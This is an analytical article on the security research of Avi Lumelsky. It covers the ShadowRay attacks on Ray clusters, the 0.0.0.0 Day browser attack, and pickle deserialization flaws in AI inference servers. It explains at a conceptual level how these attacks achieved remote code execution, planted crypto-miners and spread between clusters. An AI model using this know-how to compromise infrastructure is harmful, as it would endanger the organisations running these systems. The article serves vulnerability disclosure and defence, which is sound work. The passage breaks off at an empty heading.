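# Avi Lumelsky on the security of AI infrastructure and its software supply chain

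## Lumelsky's work and the attacks on Ray clusters

Avi Lumelsky is a security researcher who looks for flaws in the open-source software that companies use to train and run AI models. He works for Oligo Security, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting unusual behaviour in running programs. According to Oligo's biography of him, *Avi Lumelsky*, he used to work on model optimisation (making trained models run faster and on less hardware) at Deci AI, a start-up that now belongs to Nvidia. A CV on a recruiting site, Stackforce's *Avi Lumelsky*, dates the Deci job from March 2020 to January 2024, after six years in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence corps. It lists the Oligo job as current after two years and four months, which means he still held it in about spring 2026. Recruiting sites compile such pages automatically and get things wrong, but the job title on this one, AI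 security researcher in the office of Oligo's chief technology officer, matches the one Microsoft printed for a talk at BlueHat IL, its security conference in Israel.

He makes five arguments in his published work, most of which he wrote with colleagues. AI software often ships with default settings that leave it open to attack unless the user changes them. The machines that train and run models put scarce hardware, private data and a company's passwords in one place, and too many of them are reachable from the internet. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving and sending objects, can run code when a program loads it, so a model file or a network message can carry an attack. Developers copy code from each other's projects without vetting it, and copy the flaws too. Finally, static scanning, which checks source code, dependencies or settings for known problems without running the software,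 misses much of this. He concludes that companies need runtime visibility, a record of which functions, processes and connections a program uses while it runs. Oligo sells runtime visibility, so it gains if people accept that conclusion.

The attacks on Ray are where the argument about hardware and passwords meets the most evidence.

### Why thieves want an AI cluster

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by the company Anyscale, that spreads Python and AI work over many machines. A large language model does not fit in the memory of one machine, so engineers network many machines into a cluster that runs work as one system. They use Ray to train models, adjust them and serve them to users. Anyscale says that companies including Uber, Amazon and OpenAI run Ray in production.

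Users run work on a Ray cluster by submitting jobs through the Jobs API, which is reached through the same web dashboard that engineers use to monitor their work. A job can be any program, including operating system commands. The Jobs API did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard could run commands on the cluster's machines over a network, which security researchers call remote code execution. Anyscale regards this as intended behaviour because it tells users in its documentation to keep Ray inside a closed network, but many users did not do so. Some ready-made deployment recipes set the dashboard to listen on 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from every network the machine is on, including the internet if the machine has a public address.

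In March 2024 Lumelsky, Guy Kaplan and Gal Elbaz (Oligo's co-founder and chief technology officer) described for Oligo Security what an intruder can gain from a compromised cluster. AI runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and these were expensive and hard to get. When the three looked for the A6000 cards they had found in one compromised machine, Nvidia's own shop had none. An intruder can use the GPUs to run the calculations that earn cryptocurrency, known as mining, while the owner pays the bill. The intruder may also reach the models and training data that set a company apart from its competitors, because the cluster has access to them.

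A working cluster has to fetch data, download models and call outside services, so engineers leave the necessary passwords and tokens (strings of characters that stand in for a login) where the jobs can read them. On compromised clusters, the Oligo team found tokens for OpenAI accounts, which a thief could use to spend the victim's credit, and tokens for the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack. They also found database passwords, access to cloud accounts, and private keys that would open other machines built from the same template. Many of the clusters ran with full administrator rights. Lumelsky and his co-authors called AI infrastructure a potential "single point of failure" for a company. Their findings support this description, because someone who got into the cluster did not need to break into the payment account or the database separately.

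Some of the tokens the team found could endanger people who have never run Ray. These tokens were for Hugging Face, a website where developers publish trained models and download those of others, and they let the holder add models to the victim's account and overwrite existing ones. A thief could replace a company's model with a doctored version under the same name. People who later downloaded it would trust it because it came from the company's account, and if the file was of a type that can run code on loading, the thief's code would run on their machines too. That makes a break-in at one company a supply-chain risk, a danger to everyone who builds on that company's code or models. Oligo did not report that anyone had made such a swap.

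### The campaign of 2023 and 2024

Two security companies, Bishop Fox and Protect AI, and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale in late 2023. Each flaw has its own CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Anyscale fixed four of them in Ray 2.8.1. It disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which is the open Jobs API, and did not change it. Lumelsky and his colleagues at Oligo Security then discovered that criminals were already exploiting it. The company named the attacks ShadowRay, after its term "shadow vulnerability", meaning an exploitable weakness that ordinary scanners do not report because its CVE is disputed or it has none.

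Ray's dashboard keeps a history of past jobs and, if it requires no password, shows that history to any visitor. The Oligo team could therefore read what the attackers had run. Most of the clusters the team identified already had mining programs or reverse shells on them. A reverse shell is a connection that a hacked machine opens to an attacker, who can then type commands on it. Mining programs have to log in to a mining pool, a service that divides the work and the reward among many miners, and the attackers had typed their user names and passwords into the commands that Ray recorded. The researchers looked up one of those user names in a pool's public ranking and found the account in 148th place out of 3,216.

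The first miner that the team noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The oldest reverse shell in a cluster's job history was from 5 September 2023, and public records of internet scans showed an attacker's server accepting connections from that same day. Of these two traces the job history is much the better, since it records an attack on a Ray cluster, where the scan shows only that a server was switched on. Either way the attacks seem to have begun almost three months before the flaw became public on 28 November. ("At least 7 months" of exploitation, the phrase in Oligo's post, is a slight stretch: from 5 September to late March is a little under seven.)

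Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters. The researchers did not name the owners, which included medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. According to Audacy's *Hackers may have breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI*, Oligo told *Forbes* that the victims included at least three large, well-known organisations and dozens of smaller ones.

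The list of exposed secrets covers what the attackers could reach, including databases, payment accounts and models. These would have interested a competent thief, but Oligo described no emptied account or tampered model. The job histories show attackers mining coins, opening reverse shells and, on several occasions, copying out password hashes, the scrambled form in which a machine stores its users' passwords. Two institutional records of the attacks rely on Oligo's findings and add no investigation of their own. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, cites Oligo's report for every detail. OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classes the affair as an AI incident based on press articles that draw on Oligo's work.

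### ShadowRay 2.0

Oligo's researchers returned to Ray in late 2025, after they noticed some of the company's customers were running it. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, published on 18 November, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a second campaign through the same Jobs API. They attributed it to different attackers and thought it might have begun in September 2024.

This campaign spread by itself, because hijacked clusters searched for other open dashboards. The attackers first sent a small test job to great numbers of addresses. If a cluster ran it, the job contacted a server that the attackers were watching, which showed them that the cluster accepted their jobs. They then sent the real program. It looked up how many machines and processors the cluster had, and used Ray's own scheduling functions to start a copy on each machine, so the attackers did not have to break into the machines one at a time.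 The program took only about 60% of the processors, presumably so that the owner's work would continue and nobody would investigate. Several gangs competed for the same machines, and their scripts shut down each other's miners and blocked each other's mining pools.

The attackers disguised their miners by giving them the names of ordinary Linux system processes. Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that the attackers also concealed their use of GPUs. On a cluster of Nvidia A100s, 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use while Ray's dashboard showed GPU utilisation of 0%. Lumelsky and Elbaz attributed this to the miner running in a separate process that Ray's figures missed. That may well be right, but a model loaded in memory but not being queried would produce the same two readings. The campaign's second phase provides better evidence of GPU mining, because the attackers then checked each machine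 for a GPU and installed a miner made for GPUs.

The intruders also took credentials with full administrator rights to a live application's MySQL database. A network drive attached to one server held a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz described the archive as exposed but did not show that anyone had copied it. Their remark that it would unpack to petabytes is hard to believe, because it implies compression by a factor of more than four thousand.

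The attackers kept their programs on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and infected machines fetched updates from there every fifteen minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, after a report from Oligo. Five days later the attackers were using GitHub, a rival site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from that pace that the operation is probably automated. But a person could also open an account and upload some files in two hours, so the speed is better evidence of determination than of automation.

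According to the article's headline, attackers are turning "AI against itself", a description based partly on the claim that a language model wrote the attack code. Lumelsky and Elbaz inferred this from the style of the scripts, which contained tidy explanatory notes, pointless status messages, careful error handling, and a comment that reads like a reply to a request. The inference is reasonable because language models often write this way, but so do some human programmers, and the two researchers had no record of a conversation with a model to settle the question. Whether a model wrote the code matters little, because the campaign worked by submitting ordinary jobs to clusters that accepted them from anyone.

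### How much money and how many machines

Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" in ShadowRay were worth "almost a billion USD". The press has repeated this figure, and VentureBeat described it in much the same terms. The estimate does not measure actual losses or what the thieves earned, and Oligo gave no figure for their earnings.

Oligo did not publish the calculation behind the billion-dollar figure. The only price in its report is $858,480, the most that renting one GPU machine on Amazon's cloud for a year could cost at the time, or $98 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. That number is believable for hundreds of clusters with many machines each, but it is much less believable that all the machines were the most expensive kind. The A6000s that the researchers described are workstation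 cards, well below the top of the range. Lumelsky and Elbaz described a compromised cluster of more than a thousand machines in the 2025 campaign and priced it at $3 million to $4 million a year, or at most about $4,000 per machine. At that rate, a billion dollars would rent about 250,000 machines. The true value of the hardware in 2024 lay somewhere between these extremes, but it can't be determined more precisely without a list of the machines.

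Scarce GPUs made the clusters more valuable, and some attackers did seek out GPUs, but a lot of this mining would have been profitable on any large group of poorly secured computers. XMRig, the mining program used repeatedly in both campaigns, mainly mines Monero and related currencies, which were designed to be mined on ordinary processors. Some of the 2025 scripts checked for a minimum number of processors, at first four and later eight. Lumelsky's point about the concentration of credentials is more specific to AI clusters, and it does not depend on the price of GPUs.

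Using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, Lumelsky and Elbaz found 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in November 2025. They confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised, and acknowledged that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers put online to attract and study attackers. The size of the increase since 2024 is also uncertain. In one place they compared 230,000 with the "few thousand" of 2024, which would be a rise of fifty times or more, but in another they called the increase tenfold.

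Censys, a company that scans the whole internet and catalogues what it finds, published an independent count for the first campaign. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard on 28 March 2024, just after Oligo had written of thousands of compromised servers. Both figures could be right, since a cluster of a hundred machines may expose only one dashboard, and 315 dashboards would fit Oligo's "hundreds" of clusters quite well. Some owners had probably also closed their dashboards in the days after the news broke. But if 315 is the right order of magnitude for visible dashboards in 2024, then either Ray's exposure grew several hundredfold in twenty months or Shodan and Censys were counting different things. The second explanation seems more likely, at least for a large part of the difference. The honeypots that a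 famous vulnerability attracts would inflate the later count further.

Little information is available about Ray itself in 2026. OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, included a talk on ShadowRay 2.0 in the programme of its Vienna conference on 26 June. The abstract describes the campaign as still active and reports more than 230,000 exposed endpoints. This is the same figure as seven months earlier, which suggests that it was repeated rather than taken from a new scan.

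More recent counts of other exposed AI tools support the general worry. Censys found that the number of exposed AI and language-model tools had risen by more than 60%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. Cybersecurity Dive adds that exposed copies of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, rose by 169% in nine months, and those of LiteLLM nearly doubled. A company uses LiteLLM to connect to several commercial language models, so whoever breaks into it gets the company's keys to all of them. Lumelsky raised the same concern about credentials in different software. Researchers at Zenity Labs reported in June 2026 that attackers were mapping exposed model servers across the internet and trying to take over LiteLLM and Ollama, an inference server (software that loads a trained model and answers requests to it). Those attackers wanted the models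 to power their own hacking agents, a use for stolen AI infrastructure that the 2024 report did not dwell on.

A different flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593, lets a malicious web page send commands to Ray when a developer who is running it opens the page in Firefox or Safari. OSV's public advisory, *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), credits Lumelsky, as "@avilum at Oligo", with first proposing the way around Ray's check for browser traffic. Jonathan Leitschuh, then at the security company Socket, turned the idea into a working attack and reported it. Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0. On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to update or stop using Ray, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported. Because the attack goes through the browser, it can reach copies of Ray on a developer's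 own computer or inside a company's private network, which internet scans don't count.

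## Whether an insecure default is a vulnerability

Both campaigns against Ray went through the Jobs API, which had no login. The missing login does no harm on a closed network, because everyone who can reach the API has permission to use it. Once outsiders can reach the dashboard's port, however, it lets them control the whole cluster. Ray works the same way in both cases, which is why its maker and its critics could disagree about whether it had a flaw.

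CVE-2023-48022 had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and a "disputed" tag when Oligo wrote about it. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because the company does not intend Ray for use outside "a strictly controlled network environment". The CVE programme takes no side when it applies the tag, but in practice the tag favours the software's maker because many scanners skip disputed entries.

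### Anyscale's defence

Bishop Fox published its findings in late November 2023, and its researchers complained that Anyscale had dismissed them as non-issues, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023). Anyscale replied on 30 November in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It argued that people install Ray to run code on other machines, so anyone who can send a request to the dashboard is already allowed to run any program, and a flaw that lets them run one gives them no new power. Anyscale applied this reasoning even to the four flaws it did fix, calling them bugs instead of vulnerabilities. It did not consider the missing login "even a bug". In its view, users had to set up firewalls and private networks to keep strangers out.

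Anyscale also thought a login might do harm by giving users "the facade of security", a mechanism that they would trust too much. This concern has a basis in Ray's design. According to Ray's *Security*, the project's guidance for users, Ray does not try to isolate one job from another or limit what each developer on a cluster can do. A login would stop strangers, but anyone who got past it would have full access to the cluster. Two teams that shared a cluster because it had a password would have no protection from each other. The tokens that Ray eventually adopted never expire, and they travel unencrypted unless the user adds encryption. *Security* still states that a token does not replace a closed network.

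This is a good argument against relying on a login alone, but a weaker one for having none. Many users had already put dashboards on the internet without protection, and the attackers in the second campaign sent a test job to each dashboard they found. Even a crude token would have blocked that job. Anyscale's Emre Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that the company also used authentication in its own commercial services. The two cases differ somewhat, because a company that runs a service itself can make sure that the login is not the only barrier. But Anyscale evidently did not think that a login made its paying customers less safe.

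Anyscale conceded in 2023 that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as a feature. Lumelsky and his colleagues at Oligo Security reported that the company had delayed because it regarded the missing check as technical debt and expected the change to be complex and to break existing installations.

### Lumelsky's case

Lumelsky, Kaplan and Elbaz accepted that Ray has to run code, but objected that users could easily expose it without knowing. Their best evidence was Ray's own instructions. The official guide to running Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on 0.0.0.0. So did the settings for KubeRay, the tool that automates running Ray on Kubernetes. A user who followed the installation guide could therefore move closer to the exposure that the security guidance warned against.

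Kubernetes normally puts programs on a private network, where the parts of a cluster need to reach each other, so the setting exposes a cluster to the internet only if someone also forwards a port or opens a firewall. But because the dashboard listens on every network interface, that one later mistake is enough to expose the cluster.

The three also argued that "AI experts are NOT security experts". The industry experts they consulted did not know that the dashboard contained a Jobs API and had not heard of the CVE. Oligo did not say how many people it asked, so this evidence is anecdotal. The hundreds of compromised clusters are better evidence that Anyscale's warning did not reach many of the people who needed it.

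In its report, Oligo thanked Anyscale's security team for a quick response and "real concern for the safety of Ray users". It also told readers to distrust defaults and read the documentation, and wrote, "Don't rely on the maintainers". That advice seems to conflict with Oligo's complaint, because if the burden of securing open-source software falls on the user, as Oligo also wrote, then Anyscale was right about who was responsible. Still, someone can believe that a maker should choose safer settings and also advise users not to wait for the maker to do so.

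The disagreement is over whether a maker is responsible for every use it can foresee or only for the use it documents. Anyscale told users plainly to keep Ray off the internet, which is a complete defence if it is responsible only for documented use. Lumelsky's argument depends on the broader standard, under which the warning counts against Anyscale because it shows that the company expected some users to make that mistake.

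A third party can also secure the network around Ray. Red Hat's OpenShift AI, a platform for running AI, sets up a controlled network around Ray clusters by default. This fits Ray's guidance, which makes "platform providers" responsible for the network. Red Hat's default doesn't protect developers who install Ray without such a platform, and they may not realise that they have become the platform provider.

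### 0.0.0.0 Day

In August 2024, Lumelsky described an attack on people who had kept Ray off the internet. A program meant only for its own computer usually listens on 127.0.0.1, or localhost, which other machines cannot reach. But the browser on that computer can reach it, and the browser runs scripts from every website its user visits. *0.0.0.0 Day* (Lumelsky, 2024) showed how a script from a public website could use the browser to reach such a program.

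A script can ask the browser to send a request to almost any address. Browsers have long followed rules called CORS (cross-origin resource sharing), which hide the response from the script unless the other server has agreed to share it. This stops a malicious page from reading private data, but the browser has already sent the request by then, and sometimes that is all the attacker needs. Ray, for example, starts a job when the request arrives, whether or not anyone reads the response.

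Google had designed a further protection, Private Network Access, to stop such requests before they left the browser. It ranked addresses by how private they were and barred public websites from contacting the more private ones, but its list of private addresses left out 0.0.0.0. The deployment guides used 0.0.0.0 as an address to listen on, where it means every network the machine is attached to. Internet standards forbid it as a destination, but macOS and Linux treat a connection to it as a connection to the machine itself. Windows does not, so it was not affected. Lumelsky ran a test server that listened only on 127.0.0.1, and it received a request that a script on a public website had sent to 0.0.0.0.

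He demonstrated the full attack on a Ray cluster running on his own computer. He clicked a link, as a victim might in an email, and the page it opened submitted a job to the cluster. The job then opened a reverse shell to the attacker's machine. The attack worked in Safari, Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. Lumelsky reported that similar attacks worked on local copies of Selenium Grid, which automates browsers for testing, and of the inference server TorchServe, in which Oligo had found serious flaws the year before.

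This weakens Anyscale's defence even if Ray is judged only by its documented use. The victim had kept strangers off the network, but a stranger's code still came in through the browser. Anyscale could fairly blame the browser makers for letting the request through, but the request could only take over the computer because Ray required no login. Lumelsky found that many local programs lack such checks. Their developers skip them because they assume that nothing hostile can reach localhost.

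His evidence about how often websites used the gap was much weaker. He estimated that as many as 100,000 public websites might be contacting 0.0.0.0, based on a rate of 0.015% among 200 million sites. That rate would give 30,000 sites, and he did not show that any of the sites were malicious.

Browser makers had been arguing for 18 years over a question like the one in the Ray dispute. In 2006 a Firefox user reported that public websites had attacked the router on his internal network. Firefox's maintainers could not agree whether this was a vulnerability or a request for an improvement, and they closed and reopened the report while attackers kept using the technique.

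### What the browser makers did

Oligo told the browser makers about 0.0.0.0 in April 2024. Google began to block the address in Chromium 128 and planned to finish by version 133. Apple changed WebKit, Safari's browser engine, to block any request to an all-zero address, and included the change in the beta versions of iOS 18 and macOS 15. Mozilla had no immediate fix because Firefox had never restricted requests to private networks, but it changed the web standard that governs such requests so that browsers would block the address.

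Google has since given up on Private Network Access, which required local devices to signal that they accepted requests from public sites. *Ready for Developer Testing*, a notice to Chromium developers, identifies Local Network Access as the replacement, under which the browser asks the user whether to allow such requests. Developers could try the prompt from Chrome 138 (Chrome for Developers, 2025), and Google made it standard in Chrome 142.

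Firefox now has a similar prompt. Mozilla introduced it in Firefox 149 for people who use the strictest tracking protection, according to *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*. It then began releasing the prompt gradually to everyone in versions 151 to 153, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). The prompt protects more broadly than a ban on one address, although a hurried user can still click "allow". Apple's 2024 change covers only one address, and an attack on Ray published in 2025 did not need that address.

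### The flaw that Anyscale accepted

Ray's developers tried to keep browsers out of the Jobs API. Every program that requests a web page sends a label identifying itself, and the common browsers' labels all begin with "Mozilla", so Ray refused requests with such a label. A comment in the code described the check as "very weak" but hard for a browser to get around. However, web standards let a script change the label, and Firefox and Safari follow those standards, so a script running in either browser could get past the check. The attack failed in Chrome only because a bug kept Chrome from following the standards. Lumelsky first proposed this weakness, which became CVE-2025-62593.

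Jonathan Leitschuh supplied the other half of the attack, a technique called DNS rebinding. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses. The attacker's website name first leads to the attacker's server and then, once the page has loaded, to the visitor's own computer. Because the name is unchanged, the browser treats both as the same site and lets the page's script communicate freely with Ray. A malicious advertisement on an ordinary page would be enough to start the attack.

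Anyscale treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it with better checks on where requests came from. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, called CISA's listing of the flaw as exploited "accurate". The public advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) reproduces, traces the flaw to Ray's "longstanding decision" not to authenticate. Saglam did not trace it to that decision, but wrote that a token would be "a direct and effective control" against such attacks because a malicious page can neither read nor guess it. Anyscale's critics had been saying much the same since 2023. Saglam also advised users to look for dashboards that were unnecessarily set to listen on 0.0.0.0, much as Oligo had advised two years earlier.

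### A CVE for the default itself

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, included both the fix and the login that Anyscale had promised almost exactly two years earlier. The login uses token authentication. When it is enabled, a cluster rejects any request that does not carry a shared secret. The feature shipped switched off, although Saglam had announced that it would be an "opt-out", meaning on until a user switched it off.

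On the day of the release, VulnCheck, a security company authorised to issue CVE numbers, assigned a separate one, CVE-2025-34351, to Anyscale's decision to leave token authentication off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits Leitschuh with the report, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and files the issue under a standard category for insecure defaults. Because Ray now had working token authentication, the old objection that a login did not exist or would take too long to build no longer applied.

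VulnCheck withdrew the number six days later at the request of MITRE, which helps to run the CVE programme. The NVD entry now gives only two reasons, that the report did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model" and that it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The conflict would have been reason enough, since two numbers for one weakness cause confusion, but the first reason matters more for the dispute. A vendor's product security model is its own account of who must protect what, so the programme decided this case by documented use. Applied generally, that rule would let a vendor avoid a CVE for an unsafe setting by writing that customers must provide the security themselves.

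The programme has not applied it consistently even to Ray. CVE-2023-48022 describes the same open API and is still in the catalogue. It is still marked as disputed, and a new note says that customers can choose to use tokens.

### Safer defaults elsewhere, and now in Ray

Lumelsky gives Jupyter Notebook, a program for writing and running code in a browser, as an example of a better choice. Jupyter, like Ray, exists to run whatever code it receives, which seems a reason to check who is sending it. Its developers made it require a token by default, and it normally opens the browser with the token already in the link, so many users never notice the requirement.

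Requiring a token was easier for Jupyter, because one person usually runs it on one computer. In a Ray cluster, every machine and every program that connects from outside needs the same token, and a new machine without it cannot join. Anyscale's worry about breaking existing installations was therefore reasonable for large clusters. It was less reasonable for a developer's laptop, where Ray 2.52.0 could already create and use a token automatically once the feature was turned on.

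Anthropic faced the question in 2025 with MCP Inspector, a tool for testing the connectors through which AI models use other software. The tool ran a helper program on the developer's computer that would start other programs on request, without a login. Lumelsky found that a malicious website could reach the helper through 0.0.0.0 and run commands on the computer. Anthropic accepted the report as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-49596, although it could have argued that the tool was meant to start programs and was only for local use. In version 0.14.1, it made the tool require a token by default and check where requests came from. TorchServe's developers also switched to requiring a token by default, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API*, though they no longer maintain the software.

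Ray is now moving the same way. In August 2026 Saglam still described tokens as optional, but by November Ray had published a timetable in its guide to token authentication. Version 2.59 turns tokens on by default for clusters that a Python script starts on the developer's own machine. If someone who has never created a token starts a cluster from the command line, Ray still starts it without a login and prints a warning. Version 2.61 is to extend the default to every cluster, including those that span several machines. According to the guide Ray has prepared for that release, the same command will then fail until the user creates a token. Users will still be able to turn authentication off, but they will have to do so on every machine, and Ray will warn them that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

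## Pickle and copied open-source code

Ray's developers meant the Jobs API to run other people's code. Many other AI programs are only supposed to receive data, but some of them read it with pickle, which lets an attacker make them run code too.

### How loading a pickle runs code

A Python program holds its working data in memory as objects, which range from single numbers to trained models. To save an object or send it to another machine, the program has to turn it into a string of bytes, and whoever receives the bytes has to rebuild the object. Pickle does both. It can handle almost any Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include function calls.

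If the number 3.14 is stored as a Decimal, Python's type for exact decimal arithmetic, its pickle contains the name "Decimal", the text "3.14" and an instruction to call the first with the second. Python follows that instruction when it loads the pickle, and gets the number back. If someone changes the name to "print", the function that displays text on the screen, the pickle is still valid, but loading it displays 3.14. An attacker would instead name a function that passes text to the operating system as a command, and Python would call it in the same way.

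The function runs during loading, before the program can inspect the object and reject it. Python's developers don't treat this as a bug. The Python documentation's *pickle* page tells programmers never to unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source or been tampered with. Older editions of the manual have a similar warning.

An attacker who hides code in a model file has to persuade someone to download and load it. If a program unpickles messages from a network, the attacker only needs to be able to connect to it. Lumelsky's best-known work on pickle is about these network messages.

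### Safer substitutes

JSON is a text format for numbers, text, lists and similar plain data. Msgpack stores much the same things in a compact binary form. Neither can express an instruction to call a function, so loading a hostile message in either format doesn't by itself run code. But JSON can't represent types that programmers define, so they have to write code that converts their objects to plain data and back. This takes little work in a new program but a lot in one that already uses pickle in dozens of places.

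Some projects keep pickle and add a signature called an HMAC. The sender uses a secret key, shared with the receiver, to calculate a short code from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and unpickles the message only if the codes match. A match shows that the sender holds the key and that nobody altered the message on the way, but the message could still be harmful, because an attacker who takes over a machine that holds the key can sign anything. An HMAC also doesn't help much with a stranger's model, since it could prove only that the stranger made it.

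OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security, ranks these remedies in its guide for Python programmers. The guide recommends text formats such as JSON, and pickle only where no text-based design is possible. It also recommends an HMAC for data that crosses from a less trusted place to a more trusted one.

A program can also restrict pickle to an approved list of types and functions, but the protection depends on what the list allows. NVIDIA did this in part of TensorRT-LLM, its software for running language models on its own chips. According to the security company Corgea, NVIDIA first approved everything in PyTorch, a very large machine-learning library, and later cut the list to the few types the program needed. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the restricted loader that TensorRT-LLM uses for model weights. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026) lists code execution as a possible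 result of the flaw.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024 Oligo's researchers were examining Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. An inference server often consists of several programs that exchange messages, and Llama Stack's used ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library, for this. The Python version of the library, PyZMQ, includes recv_pyobj, a two-line convenience function that receives a message and unpickles it. Llama Stack called this function on a network socket, a connection point for other programs, without checking who sent the message. Anyone who could reach the socket could therefore run commands on the server.

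Oligo reported the flaw to Meta on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a fix eleven days later, according to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*. The flaw was in Meta's default program for running models, so users who had connected Llama Stack to an outside service to run them were not affected.

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) reported that the team had found the same weakness in five more projects: TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max, Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve, and the popular open-source inference servers vLLM and SGLang. The projects responded differently.

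| Software | CVE for Oligo's finding | Response and later state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.0.41 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Declined to repair the old engine, which was already off by default; later listed version 0.10.0 as patched |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added an HMAC; fixed from version 0.18.2, with related flaws disclosed in 2026 |
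| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack; fixed from version 25.6 |
| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes by November 2025; further pickle flaws in 2026 |
| Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

Press reports, such as The Hacker News (2025), gave the Llama Stack flaw two severity scores, 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical). The public record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2024) reproduces, shows that CISA added the lower score, though Oligo attributed it to Meta. The higher score came from Snyk, a security company, which used a different version of the scoring system. Snyk's score under the version that CISA used was 9.8, so the gap between their assessments is wider than the press reports suggest.

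CISA reached 6.3 by rating the effects on the server's confidentiality, integrity and availability as low. Those ratings are hard to defend, because someone who can run any command on a server can usually read its data, alter it or shut the server down. CISA itself classes the technical impact as "total" in the same record. Changing all three ratings to high and leaving everything else the same gives a score of 8.8. Snyk's score was more accurate, at least for a server that strangers could reach.

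### The maintainers' reply

Lumelsky listed the vLLM flaw as critical and said the project had fixed it by moving to a new engine, the part of the program that runs the model. But vLLM's maintainers wrote in their advisory, which MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025) reproduces, that they had "decided not to fix this issue". They explained that a repair would have been "fairly invasive", that the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and that they expected few users to run it in the vulnerable way, with one model split across several machines. They advised anyone doing so to use a secure network. By both accounts, users who kept the default engine were safe, but the flaw had not been fixed for anyone still running the old engine across several machines. The project's own copy of the advisory, vLLM (2025), now lists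 0.10.0 as the patched version.

The maintainers' position is stronger than it first looks, because an attacker can't simply connect to the vulnerable program. In a vLLM cluster of this kind, the secondary machines connect to a primary machine and unpickle what it sends them. An attacker first has to take over the primary machine or redirect the traffic on the local network. The severity score of 8.0, which is high but not critical, assumes an attacker on a neighbouring network.

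A closed network still does little against the threat the maintainers themselves described, in which an intruder takes over the primary machine and uses the flaw to reach all the others, because that intruder is already inside the network. An HMAC wouldn't stop the attack either, because the primary machine would need the key to send its ordinary messages, so the intruder would have it too. A plain data format would stop it, because the secondary machines would no longer unpickle anything.

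NVIDIA also described the attacker as someone with local access to the server, and it scored its flaw, CVE-2025-23254, at 8.8. Lumelsky cited a critical score of 9.3 from the National Vulnerability Database, but the copy of that database's entry in GCVE (2025) has only NVIDIA's score and lists the database's own analysis as pending. In May 2026, NVIDIA and the database disagreed over two more flaws in how TensorRT-LLM loads data. Corgea reported that the database scored both at 9.8, while NVIDIA, assuming a local attacker, gave them 7.5 and 6.3. As Corgea pointed out, the right score depends on who can get data to the vulnerable program, and on a GPU cluster that several customers share, a "local" attacker may be another customer.

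NVIDIA's HMAC protected one channel, but others remained vulnerable. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes how unauthorised ZeroMQ messages could lead to code execution through TensorRT-LLM's image-generation server. NVD's *CVE-2026-47472 Detail* describes a flaw in the messages between TensorRT-LLM's own processes, which an attacker already running as the same user could exploit.

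Modular's exposure was small. MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) limits the flaw to servers on which the operator had switched on one experimental feature.

PyZMQ's maintainer held the application responsible. He agreed that programs should use recv_pyobj only with trusted senders, but told Oligo that running it on an open socket "isn't a choice pyzmq makes" and that Meta had made an unsafe one. Anyscale defended Ray in a similar way, but the defence is stronger for PyZMQ because a messaging library's developers can't know whether a programmer will connect it to the internet or to another process on the same machine, whereas an inference server's developers decide that themselves.

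### How many servers were at risk

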